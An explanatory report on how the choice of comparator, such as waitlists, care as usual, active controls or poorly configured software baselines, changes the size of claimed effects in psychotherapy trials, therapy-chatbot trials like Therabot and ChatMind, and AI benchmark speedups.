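# How the choice of comparison baseline inflates claims about AI systems

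## What a comparison baseline is and how it sets the size of a claim

A comparison baseline, or comparator, is whatever researchers measure an AI system's result against. It may be a group of patients on a waiting list, a panel of doctors taking the same test, an older model, or the crash rate of human drivers. Claims that a system works, outperforms people or is safer than before are claims about a difference between two results, and the size of that difference depends on both.

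When the outcome is a score, the difference is a subtraction:

effect = average outcome with the AI system − average outcome with the comparator

A large effect can come from a good system or from a poor comparator, and the final number gives no hint of which.

Claims about speed and cost are usually ratios. "1.4 times faster" means the comparator needed 1.4 times as much of some resource as the new method to reach some target. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a review of algorithms for training neural networks, points out that the resource may be seconds, steps or arithmetic operations, the target can vary, and the comparator may use settings that nobody tuned for it. These choices determine how broadly the claim applies without making it false.

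### The vocabulary of trials

Most of the useful terms come from medicine. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to two or more groups, or "arms". One arm gets the treatment being tested and the control arm does not. Chance assignment makes the arms alike on average in age, severity of illness, motivation and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference in outcomes to the treatment.

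The control arm is there because people change anyway. Many sign up for a trial when they feel at their worst, and some would have recovered without help. (Medical papers also use "baseline" for a patient's score on entering the trial. That is a different thing, and "starting score" is a clearer name for it.)

Control arms differ in what they offer participants. People in a waitlist control get nothing during the trial but are promised the treatment after it ends. Those in a care-as-usual control get whatever care is ordinarily available. Those in an active control get another activity or treatment, such as a workbook or a general chatbot.

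Trials of the same problem often use different questionnaires, so researchers put their results on a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size, written d, or g when corrected for small samples. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, warn that if two trials find the same difference in points, the one with the more varied participants will have a smaller effect size. A four-point difference gives an effect size of 0.67 when the standard deviation is 6 and 0.5 when it is 8.

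Every such number is an estimate from a limited sample, so it needs a confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty. BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* explains that if researchers repeated a study endlessly and their assumptions held, 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true effect. People often misread this as a 95% chance that any one interval contains the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

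A meta-analysis combines several trials into one figure. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods are a form of weighted average, in which precise trials (usually the large ones) count for more. Each number in the average is already a difference from some comparator.

### One app, three comparators

In an invented example, people who use a therapy app for depression improve by 6 points on a symptom scale. People on a waitlist improve by 2 points, people in care as usual by 4, and people in an active control by 5. Each arm has 100 people and a standard deviation of 6.

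| Comparator | Its own improvement | App minus comparator (95% interval) | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 2 points | 4 points (2.3 to 5.7) | 0.67 |
| Care as usual | 4 points | 2 points (0.3 to 3.7) | 0.33 |
| Active control | 5 points | 1 point (−0.7 to 2.7) | 0.17 |

The app and its users' improvement are the same in every row, but the effect size in the first row is four times that in the last. The conclusion also changes, from a clear benefit over the waitlist to no significant difference from the active control, where the interval includes zero.

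Pooling trials in a meta-analysis doesn't remove the effect of the baseline. Suppose a meta-analysis of the app includes four waitlist trials for every active-control trial, all of the same size. The average effect is 0.57. With the proportions reversed, it is 0.27. Two reviewers of the same app could therefore differ by about a factor of two without making any arithmetic errors, because their trials used different mixes of comparators.

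In real trials, the measured effect of a treatment can shrink as the comparison baseline gets stronger. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis of group therapy, found an effect size of g = 0.89 against waitlists and minimal attention, 0.28 against care as usual and −0.12 against active controls. Only the 0.89 was distinguishable from zero. The three figures come from different sets of trials, so other differences between those trials may explain some of the gap.

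### Which question the comparator fits

Each row of the table is a correct answer to a different question. Comparing the app with a waitlist shows whether it is better than nothing, and comparing it with care as usual shows whether it is better than what people get now. Comparing it with an active control shows whether it is better than something else people could do with the same time. If that control is the strongest treatment available, the comparison also shows whether the app beats the best alternative.

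*The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) presents the advice of a panel of trial specialists convened by the US National Institutes of Health. The panel based its advice on the purpose a comparator serves: showing whether a treatment works at all, how well it does against a relevant alternative, or how and why it works. A comparator that suits one of these purposes is unlikely to suit another. A waitlist or an untreated group is the right choice for testing whether a treatment works at all, because a control arm that receives even a weak treatment leaves that question open.

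A low baseline is not an error in itself. Freedland and colleagues use "formidability" to mean how much improvement a comparator produces, and they object to treating it as a measure of a trial's rigour. Early in a treatment's development, the more serious risk is that researchers drop a promising idea because it failed to beat a strong comparator. The comparator should get harder to match later, when health services are deciding what to adopt, because adopting a useless treatment is then the more serious risk.

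That defence of waitlists holds only if somebody runs the harder trial, and its cost makes that less likely. In the invented example, a standard calculation shows that a trial needs about 35 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the app's advantage over the waitlist, about 140 for its advantage over care as usual, and about 565 for its advantage over the active control. The panel notes that a small grant may pay for a comparison with no treatment but not for one with an alternative.

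The comparators' names don't fully describe them. Waiting for promised help may prolong symptoms, which would make a waitlist worse than no treatment. Care as usual varies from place to place, even within one country. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* that a treatment's relative benefit may shrink where ordinary care is richer than it was in the trial. In a town where care as usual brings 5.5 points of improvement instead of 4, the invented app's effect size drops from 0.33 to 0.08. Readers can only make that adjustment if they know what the control arm received, and about 30% of the pain trials with a usual-care arm give no information on what that care might have included.

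Some active controls are treatments that patients might really choose. Others are artificial activities that researchers design to provide the same attention as the therapy without its supposed active ingredient, but they seldom match it closely. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy for recurrent depression with lessons about the illness. Both courses had 16 sessions, but each lesson was 30 minutes shorter than a therapy session, and 73% of participants completed at least 12 lessons, compared with 87% for the therapy. Any advantage for the therapy could therefore be partly due to longer sessions and better attendance.

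The error is to report an effect measured against one baseline as if it had been measured against another. If a company quotes d = 0.67 to a health service whose patients already receive care, that figure is the benefit over no care. The health service needs the benefit over current care, which is half as large. A randomised trial estimates how well a treatment does relative to the particular comparator in it, and the panel also rejects the assumption that the purpose of such a trial is to measure a treatment's absolute effect.

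### Three faults

A claim can go wrong in the choice of comparator, in the way researchers run it, or in the sentence that reports the result.

A comparator is wrong when it does not fit the question. Mann and Djulbegovic (2012) collect cases from drug research in the James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits*. In one count, 81 of 102 trials of a newer class of rheumatoid arthritis drugs used a placebo, and many of their patients went without treatments that might have helped. The choice of comparator also affects safety claims. A pooled analysis compared painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors with two older painkillers, diclofenac and naproxen, on the rate of vascular events such as heart attacks. The relative risk, which is the rate on COX-2 inhibitors divided by the rate on the older drug, was 0.92 against diclofenac, with an interval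 that included 1, so no difference was apparent. Against naproxen it was 1.57, or 57% more events. A later trial randomised over 34,000 arthritis patients to a COX-2 inhibitor or diclofenac and detected no difference in cardiovascular events. Critics called the result predictable because diclofenac was already known to have a similar toxicity.

A badly executed comparator is a suitable one that researchers have put at a disadvantage, on purpose or through neglect. In drug trials, the problem is usually the dose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, explains that too low a dose in the control arm exaggerates the new drug's benefit, while too high a dose hides the new drug's relative harms. As an example of overdosing, Mann and Djulbegovic cite eight company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with a fixed high dose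 of the older drug haloperidol. Patients on the newer drugs predictably had fewer movement-related side effects.

An apparent speedup can come mostly from how the baseline is configured. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined tests in which language models write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The tests compared the models' code with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, running in a number format called FP32. On one level of the benchmark, code by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran 1.67 times as fast as PyTorch. When the researchers switched PyTorch to TF32, a format in which the same chips multiply matrices faster, the figure fell to 0.88, meaning the model's code was slower than the library. Stricter correctness tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

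This fault is common in at least one area of AI research. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which tracks methods for learning from network-shaped data, found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed gave some rival method a clearly worse score than another paper had already recorded for it. A claim can still survive proper tuning of the rival. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) describes a search routine for graphics chips whose author gave the competing library every applicable improvement that the new routine had received. The library became two to three times faster, but the new routine still won, by a margin that is much easier to believe. The extra work took about a third of the effort already going into the project.

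A conclusion can mislead by leaving out the comparator, even if the trial is sound and its control arm well chosen. When the conclusion reads "the app reduces depression", readers supply whichever comparison comes to mind, such as treatment by a therapist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template in which a claim names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the alternative it was compared with, and the period. A claim that does not fit the template has typically gone further than its evidence. For the invented app, a fair sentence would be: "Among adults with depression, access to the app produced 4 points more improvement (2.3 to 5.7) over eight weeks than a place on a waiting list."

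### When the baseline hides an effect

A comparator can also make a system look weaker than it is. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a consensus paper by specialists in stroke rehabilitation, warns against control treatments that contain the same active ingredients as the treatment under test, because they push the result towards no difference. If the workbook in the invented trial teaches the same exercises as the app, then d = 0.17 measures what the app adds beyond the printed exercises. The exercises may still help participants in both arms a great deal.

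Leakage has a similar effect. AI tools are easy to get, so people in a control arm may use one without telling the researchers. Suppose half of the waitlist group finds a similar app and improves by 6 points instead of 2. The waitlist group's average improvement rises to 4 points, and the measured effect size falls from 0.67 to 0.33, although the app works as well as before.

A small difference from a strong comparator can also be mistaken for equivalence. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that trial reports sometimes claim two treatments are equivalent merely because the trial failed to show that one was better. The interval of −0.7 to 2.7 points in the table does not establish equivalence, because the app could be slightly worse than the active control or could beat it by more than the 2 points separating the app from care as usual. To show equivalence, researchers have to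 decide beforehand how small a difference would count as none, then run a trial large enough to rule out anything bigger.

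## Why waitlist controls make psychotherapy look stronger

Psychotherapy trials tend to report larger effects when the control arm is a waitlist, and the most evidence for this is in depression. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Each trial compared a psychological treatment for adult depression with a waitlist (141 trials) or care as usual (195 trials), and three trials counted in both groups used both controls. Every treatment included some support from a person, so the results do not cover fully automated programs.

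The average effect size of psychotherapy was g = 0.95 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.04) against waitlists and 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) against care as usual. Therapy looks one and a half times as strong in the waitlist trials. The difference of 0.32 is about as large as the average advantage of antidepressants over placebo, which Cuijpers and colleagues give as 0.30.

The two sets of trials differed in other ways. Waitlist trials more often recruited volunteers from the community or tested guided self-help, and less often tested individual therapy or treated women with depression around childbirth. Any of these differences could affect how much people improve. The researchers therefore put every characteristic on which the trials differed significantly into one regression, and the type of control arm still predicted the effect size. The gap also remained when they dropped outlying results, kept only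 the trials at low risk of bias, or adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of trials with striking results to get published more often. They could not adjust for characteristics missing from their database, such as medication use. Only 36% of the trials were at low risk of bias, and results varied widely within both sets.

Therapy for depression still appears to help patients. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* (Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports every meta-analysis they considered defensible on 415 trials, a total of 4,281 analyses. The average effect was 0.56, and 90% of the effects exceeded 0.24, a proposed threshold for a difference that matters to patients. Restricting the analysis to waitlist trials raised the estimated effect, as did keeping trials at high risk of bias and not correcting for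 publication bias.

### Where the gap arises

A therapy can show a larger advantage over a control group because the treated patients do better or because the control patients do worse. Cuijpers and colleagues checked for both by measuring how far each group moved from its starting score.

| | Waitlist trials | Care-as-usual trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy against control (g) | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
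| Improvement in the control arm (g) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Improvement in the therapy arm (g) | 1.52 | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Control patients whose symptoms halved | 16% | 19% | 3 points |
| Therapy patients whose symptoms halved | 42% | 36% | 6 points |

Measured by average improvement, most of the gap comes from the control arms. Waitlisted people improved by 0.27 less than people in usual care, which is 84% of the 0.32 gap in the top row. The therapy arms differed by only 0.08, which chance could easily explain. The 84% is approximate because the two differences add up to 0.35 rather than 0.32. The totals differ because the improvement figures are scaled by the spread of scores at the start of treatment, while the top row uses the spread at the end, and because not every trial reported enough data for both.

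The response rates are less clear-cut. Therapy beat the waitlist by 26 percentage points and usual care by 17. Differences between the control arms account for 3 points of that 9-point gap, and differences between the therapy arms account for 6. The difference between the therapy arms was not significant in the main comparison (p = 0.27) but became significant after the researchers adjusted for the trials' other characteristics (p = 0.01). They treat this result cautiously because they ran so many tests. Few control patients come near a 50% reduction in symptoms, so response rates may miss much of the change in their symptoms. Still, waitlist trials may also enrol people who respond better to therapy.

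Publication bias may partly explain why waitlist patients appear to improve so little. A trial whose control patients barely improve is more likely to show a significant benefit for the therapy, and so more likely to be published. After adjustment for this bias, the difference between the two kinds of control arm was no longer significant (p = 0.25), although the gap in the top row still was. There is good evidence that waitlist trials report bigger effects, but the explanation that their control patients improve less is likely rather than settled.

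Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waitlists inflate effects by "artificially reducing" change in the control arm. Their comparison can't show that the reduction is artificial, because it has no group that was neither treated nor waiting for treatment. If usual care helps people, they will improve more than people on a waitlist even when waiting does no harm. In that case, the waitlist estimate of 0.95 is a fair estimate of therapy's benefit over no treatment. If waiting holds people back, 0.95 overstates even that benefit.

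### Why waitlisted people improve less

The simplest explanation is that usual care works. For depression, it can include medication or a doctor's attention. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examined only the control arms of 107 trials of digital treatments for depression. After roughly six to eleven months, people receiving usual care had improved by 0.95 from their starting scores, more than people in any other kind of control arm.

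Usual care is not always better than waiting, though. *Control condition design and implementation features in controlled trials* (Mohr et al., 2014) found that therapy for depression had almost the same effect against usual care as against a waitlist, between 0.93 and 0.95, and a smaller effect against no treatment. This more likely means that the trials differed in other ways, or that usual care in many of them amounted to very little, than that usual care is worse than no treatment. An earlier paper by Mohr, Spring and colleagues, *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials*, warned that a trial's result can depend as much on the control condition as on the treatment.

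People on a waitlist may also put off changing, because they take "you will get the programme in four weeks" as an instruction to do nothing until then. Researchers have tested this by giving everyone the same help and telling only half of them that they were on a waitlist.

In *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) tested the effect of being put on a waiting list. They gave the same personalised feedback on drinking to 185 problem drinkers who had answered newspaper advertisements in Toronto. They told half that this was the treatment, and the other half that it was some information to have while they waited four weeks for treatment. After four weeks, the groups did not differ on any of the three planned measures. On a fourth measure, which the researchers added afterwards, 27.6% of those told they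 were being treated were drinking within safe limits, against 13.6% of those told they were waiting.

The clearest difference was among people who had already started trying to drink less when they joined. Those who believed they were in treatment went from 32.6 drinks a week to 14.5, and those who believed they were waiting went from 35.5 to 21.4. Among people less ready to change, the two groups ended up drinking almost the same amount. This pattern fits the idea that a waitlist interrupts people who are about to act. But the subgroups had only 33 to 46 people each, and the study had no calculation of the sample size needed.

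A much larger experiment did not find a clear effect. In *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024), researchers randomised 3,388 people who had looked online for help with their drinking. After a month, those told they had immediate access reported drinking 5% less than those told they had to wait, with an interval from 17% less to 8% more. Only 954 people, or 28%, supplied data at follow-up. The two groups also differed in how much they engaged with the material, so any effect of being told to wait could come from reading less of the programme as well as from delaying change. Cunningham and colleagues had noted the same weakness in their own design.

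People on a waitlist may also not look for help elsewhere because they expect to get it soon. The evidence here is thinner. Gunnarsson, McCambridge and Bendtsen (2023), in *Reactions to being allocated to a waiting list control group*, surveyed drinkers who had spent four months waiting for a digital programme, and 572 of 1,066 replied. When asked what they had decided to do, 55% said they would motivate themselves and cut down, 16% found other support, 17% carried on drinking until the programme arrived, and 11% gave up on the idea of cutting down. The last two groups were drinking markedly more at follow-up. So more than a quarter reported the kind of stalling that would make a treatment look better by comparison. Because the survey had no group of people who were not waiting, it cannot show how many would have stalled or found other help without the wait.

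Expectations are the hardest cause to assess, because they could work in either direction. Disappointment might make people give up, or drive them to find something else. In the same survey, 42% said their first reaction to the wait was frustration, irritation or disappointment, while 38% were interested in the information they received instead. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest that a waitlist may disappoint people less than other control arms do, since the treatment is still coming. A related experiment, *Effects of study design and allocation on self-reported alcohol consumption* (Kypri, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), varied only what students believed about their group, telling some that they were in the intervention group of a trial and others that they were in the control group. The first group's total drinking was 0.97 times the second's, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.02, so any effect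 was small.

All of these experiments concern drinking, so their results may not apply to depression. For some problems, waiting may even have the opposite effect. *Methodological Aspects in Randomized Clinical Trials of Nutritional Interventions* mentions studies in which people lost weight while on the waiting list for a weight-loss programme, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

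### Is waiting worse than no treatment?

The strongest claim against waitlists is that they do harm. A nocebo is something inert that makes people worse because of what they expect from it. In *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014) analysed 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression, with 2,730 participants, and compared people on a waitlist with people who got no treatment and expected none later. The odds of responding were 2.9 times higher with no treatment (interval 1.3 to 5.7).

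*It's all in the control group*, The Mental Elf's summary of the study for clinicians, makes clear that this comparison is indirect. It relies on how CBT fared against each control. The odds of responding to CBT were 6.26 times the odds of responding on a waitlist and 2.36 times the odds with no treatment. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.7, close to the 2.9 from the network meta-analysis, a statistical model that fits all such comparisons together. The method is sound if the waitlist trials and the no-treatment trials were otherwise alike.

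There are good reasons to doubt the result. The difference did not persist when Furukawa and colleagues adjusted for publication bias. Small trials had systematically different results from large ones, most noticeably when CBT was compared with a waitlist. If small waitlist trials with disappointing results went unpublished, CBT's advantage over waitlists would be exaggerated, and a network meta-analysis would attribute the excess to the waitlist. Only a quarter of the trials were at low risk of bias, and the researchers could not run their planned checks on high-quality trials alone.

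The estimate is also suspiciously large. If 16% of waitlisted people respond, as in the later and larger set of trials, odds 2.9 times higher would mean that 36% of untreated people respond. That is almost twice the 19% in care as usual, and it equals the rate among people who received therapy in the care-as-usual trials. The bottom of the interval, with odds 1.3 times higher, would give a more believable 20%.

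Waitlisted people in Tong and colleagues' digital trials improved by 0.29, but this does not refute the nocebo idea, as Tong and colleagues think it does. Depression often lifts by itself. In one review they cite, 53% of people on waitlists or in primary care remitted within a year. People could improve while waiting and still improve less than they would have if nobody had promised them treatment. Settling the question requires a comparison with untreated people.

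The most detailed recent comparison of that kind is *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* (Caldwell, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 90 trials of CBT-based programmes to prevent anxiety and depression in pupils. Reviews in this field commonly merge waitlists, no intervention and ordinary lessons into a single control group. Caldwell, who had also worked on the 2014 study, and her colleagues analysed them separately.

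Separating the controls changed the conclusion about anxiety in pupils at higher risk or with early symptoms. The programmes beat a waitlist by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.50) but had no detectable benefit over no intervention. That estimate favoured no intervention by 0.04, with an interval from 0.26 in favour of no intervention to 0.18 in favour of the programmes. Pupils who received no intervention also did better than those on a waitlist, by 0.37 (0.11 to 0.66). When the researchers merged the controls in the usual way, the programmes appeared to work, with an effect of 0.21.

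Waitlists and no intervention did not clearly differ for depression in the same kind of pupils, or in programmes for whole classes or year groups. In the anxiety analysis, pupils in control arms that offered general support did worse than pupils who got nothing, by 0.67. Differences between the trials are a more likely explanation than support making children anxious, and they could also account for some of the waitlist's poor result. Readers should therefore be wary of the other anxiety figures. Caldwell and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

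### The case for waitlists

Waitlists are popular despite these problems partly for an ethical reason. Everyone who joins eventually gets the treatment, which matters to clinicians who believe in it. *The tracking and reducing alcohol consumption (TRAC) intervention for veterans*, which describes a trial with 50 veterans who had HIV and misused alcohol, acknowledges that waitlists inflate effects. The trial used one anyway because the veterans' care providers wanted everybody to have the programme as soon as possible.

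A waitlist also makes it easier to recruit for a trial. Caldwell and colleagues note that schools may see little point in joining a study only to carry on as usual, and that the promise of the programme afterwards gives them a reason to sign up and stay. The trial is also cheaper, because a larger effect takes fewer people to detect. By the calculation used for the invented app, an effect of 0.95 takes about 18 people per arm, and an effect of 0.63 takes about 40. Researchers who choose a waitlist therefore benefit from the inflated effect, whatever their reasons.

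The best argument for waitlist controls applies where people would have to wait anyway. *Measuring the impact of psychological therapy* (2023) describes a Danish trial of therapy for young adults whose parents had abused alcohol or drugs. In the four cities involved, the charity's waiting list was already longer than a year. The researchers randomised people to start at once or a year later, so the control group got roughly what it would have got without the trial. A lottery is also a fair way to allocate places when there are not enough for everyone.

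That defence holds only to the extent that the trial's wait matches the real one. Bendtsen, Gunnarsson and McCambridge (2021) point out in their plan for the large drinking experiment that where no waiting list exists, nobody outside the trial could be on one. The length of the wait matters too. In *A Group-Based Telehealth Intervention for Birth Trauma*, an Australian trial, the control group waited six weeks, while people there typically wait six months or more for mental health services. Waiting for a fixed date six weeks away could well affect someone differently from waiting with no end date.

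People who defend waitlists on ethical grounds seldom consider that the promise of later treatment may harm the participants it is supposed to protect, by stalling those who were about to change. Cunningham and colleagues urge caution about assigning such people to wait. Treating the control group also ends the comparison. The veterans on the waitlist started the programme at week 8, so when participants completed questionnaires at weeks 16 and 24, there was no untreated group to compare with those treated first. The trial therefore could not show by a randomised comparison whether the benefit lasted.

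Researchers can offer the control group treatment afterwards without telling them they are on a waiting list. *Effects of a drinking motives and readiness to change tailored digital alcohol intervention*, a trial protocol, takes this approach and gives the control group an evidence-based programme at the end. The team plans to compare the results with those of its own earlier trial, which used an open waitlist, to estimate how much bias the open list caused. A drawback is that participants do not know the full design when they take part.

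Cuijpers and colleagues advise against using waitlists in any depression trial, though they concede that no ideal control exists. Their advice goes too far for a treatment's first trial, where Freedland and colleagues' defence of waitlists applies. It is reasonable for established kinds of therapy, because hundreds of trials have already settled whether they outperform a waitlist. Trials of newer products still often use easier comparisons. In *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, a review of self-guided apps, 58% of the studies used only passive controls such as a waitlist or no treatment.

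## What therapy chatbots add when the control group does something

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot compared it with a waitlist. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, an app that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a large language model and trained on expert-selected therapy dialogues. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults across the United States who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

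### Therabot's three baselines

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, the university's announcement of the results, mixes three baselines, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Baseline | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own starting scores | Depression symptoms down 51%, anxiety 31%, concerns about weight and body image 19% | Users felt better after eight weeks |
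| Waitlist | Larger improvement than the waitlist on all three problems | Access to Therabot helped more than waiting |
| Past results of psychotherapy | "Comparable" to outpatient therapy | A guess worth testing |

The 51% is the average fall from the users' own starting scores. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary for clinicians, reports both groups' changes on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, Therabot users improved by 7.93 points and people on the waitlist by 4.22. If both groups started with the same average score, the waitlist group's score fell by about 27%, more than half the improvement seen in Therabot users.

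The same problem affects the usual threshold for a clinically meaningful change, a fall of 5 points. Therabot users passed it on average, but the waitlist group came within a point of it.

Symptom scores can fall substantially even when a chatbot has no detectable advantage over doing nothing. *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) compared two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety with a waitlist. On a secondary measure, general anxiety, users of the psychodynamic version improved by d = 0.71 from their starting scores and users of the CBT version by 0.43. Compared with the waitlist, the effects were 0.12 and 0.06, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), anxiety fell significantly both in young adults who received CBT from an AI system and in those who received it from peer counsellors, but in the main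 analysis neither group did better than people who received nothing.

Therabot beat its control arm. Depression scores differed by 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) after four weeks and 0.79 after eight, and for weight concerns it was 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) and then 0.63. The effect size for depression in the journal article is 0.85 to 0.90, but dividing the difference in points by the standard deviation of the changes gives only about 0.6. Even against the same control group, the effect size depends on how researchers scale it.

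The trial is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, since it was randomised and only seven people dropped out. It doesn't show which part of the experience helped. Users got daily prompts, the novelty of a new app and an average of six hours of conversation, and they knew they were in the treatment group. Staff also read the chatbot's replies after it sent them, intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. Therabot might do better or worse without that supervision.

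The claim that the chatbot matches therapists has the least support. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results with those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial did not give any participants therapy from a person, so the claim depends on an indirect comparison with other trials.

A comparison between a chatbot and therapists has to use the same baseline for both. Therabot's published effect size of 0.85 to 0.90 is slightly below the 0.95 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapy against waitlists. Comparing it with their figure of 0.63 for psychotherapy against care as usual would make the chatbot look better than therapists. Even the like-for-like comparison is weak, because Therabot's participants had answered an online advertisement and may have been unusually open to AI. The more cautious scaling puts Therabot's effect at about 0.6, well below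 0.95.

Users rated their trust in Therabot and their sense of working together with it about as highly as patients rate human therapists. This comparison, too, relies on earlier samples, and a good relationship with a chatbot may not bring the same benefit as one with a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for trials with an active control, and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

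### A specialised chatbot against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta and colleagues (2026) compared the therapy app ChatMind with two control groups, one given ChatGPT and one given no intervention. ChatMind uses a generative model to deliver solution-focused brief therapy, in which the user describes a problem and the chatbot guides them towards a small step that would improve it. Of the 147 people in the analysis, 44 were in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the group with no intervention.

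ChatMind users were supposed to complete three structured sessions a week for three weeks. The ChatGPT group had to talk to the ordinary ChatGPT app just as often, for at least ten minutes each time, about whatever was bothering them. The researchers asked the third group not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

In the table, a positive number means that the first-named group improved more.

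| Comparison | Depression on the PHQ-9, d (95% interval) | Depression on a second scale | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against no intervention | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) |
| ChatGPT against no intervention | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |

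On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than people with no intervention. If the trial had included only these two groups, its main result would have been a moderate benefit from a specialised therapy chatbot. But the trial also tested ChatGPT, a general chatbot with no therapeutic set-up, and its users improved by 2.47 points more than the untreated group, about 93% of ChatMind's gain. Neither gain reached 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

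The direct comparison with ChatGPT leaves open whether ChatMind's design adds anything. The interval runs from −0.39 to 0.46, so the app could be worse than ChatGPT, or better by almost as much as its whole advantage over no intervention. The researchers had calculated that 16 people per group could detect an effect of 1.24, which is larger than therapists achieve against waitlists. Detecting a more realistic advantage of 0.2 over ChatGPT would take about 390 people per group.

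Dropout makes the result even less certain, and the paper reports conflicting figures for it. In the text, 55 of the 147 people (37%) did not complete the final survey, with similar losses in each group. A table of participants' characteristics lists 76 dropouts (52%), including 66% of the ChatMind group and 44% of the untreated group. If the higher figures are right, the ChatMind result depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about the people who left. Among only the people who completed the study as instructed, the order reversed and ChatGPT users had slightly larger falls in depression.

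ChatMind users were also less likely to complete all nine sessions (39%, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group). Kuta and colleagues suggest that the promotional code needed to open ChatMind put some people off, and that its fixed structure may have been less engaging than free conversation. If the code was the problem, the trial makes the app look weaker than it is, because sign-up would be easy to fix. If people prefer unstructured chat, the low use is a weakness of the app itself and should count against it.

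Kuta and colleagues call the untreated group an assessment-only control, but every participant was going to get access to ChatMind after the three weeks, so in practice it was a waitlist. The 0.47 and the 0.44 could therefore both be inflated for the same reasons as in other waitlist trials. The comparison between the two chatbots is less exposed to this problem because both groups had a chatbot to use during the three weeks.

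The first author had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped to develop the app, though researchers outside the company analysed the data. Some participants came through another of the company's apps. These ties make the near-zero difference from ChatGPT more credible, since the company had no incentive to find it. The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, the model available to free users in late 2024 and early 2025. Current general chatbots are much more capable, so a developer would need a new trial to show that a specialised product is worth having today.

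### The digital placebo

ChatGPT may have helped people by giving them useful advice. It may also have helped by giving them a reason to stop three times a week and think about their problems, with an app they expected to do them good. Torous and Firth (2016) called the second kind of benefit the digital placebo effect, by analogy with the improvement people show after taking a pill with no active drug.

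The source of an improvement matters a great deal to a health service deciding whether to pay for a specialised app, though it may not matter to the person who feels better. A cheaper product could provide the same attention and routine. The control arm determines how much of the placebo effect remains in a trial's result.

| Control arm | What the measured difference includes |
|---|---|
| Waitlist | Everything about using the chatbot, including attention, expectation and routine, plus any harm from waiting |
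| E-book | The therapeutic method and the conversation, plus any extra time and attention that the chatbot attracts |
| Sham app | The therapeutic content alone, if the sham is a good match |
| General chatbot | The specialised design, such as session structure and therapeutic instructions |
| Human therapy | How the chatbot compares with a treatment people might really choose |

A sham app is the closest digital equivalent of a dummy pill. To build one, researchers copy the real app and replace the part they think helps people. Suppose the invented therapy app from the start of this report teaches CBT exercises in ten-minute daily sessions. Its sham version would have the same screens, reminders, daily mood questions and session length, but with neutral articles instead of exercises. The researchers would tell all participants that they were comparing two well-being apps. They would ask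 participants how much they expected to improve, and log how long each person used the app, to check that the two groups matched.

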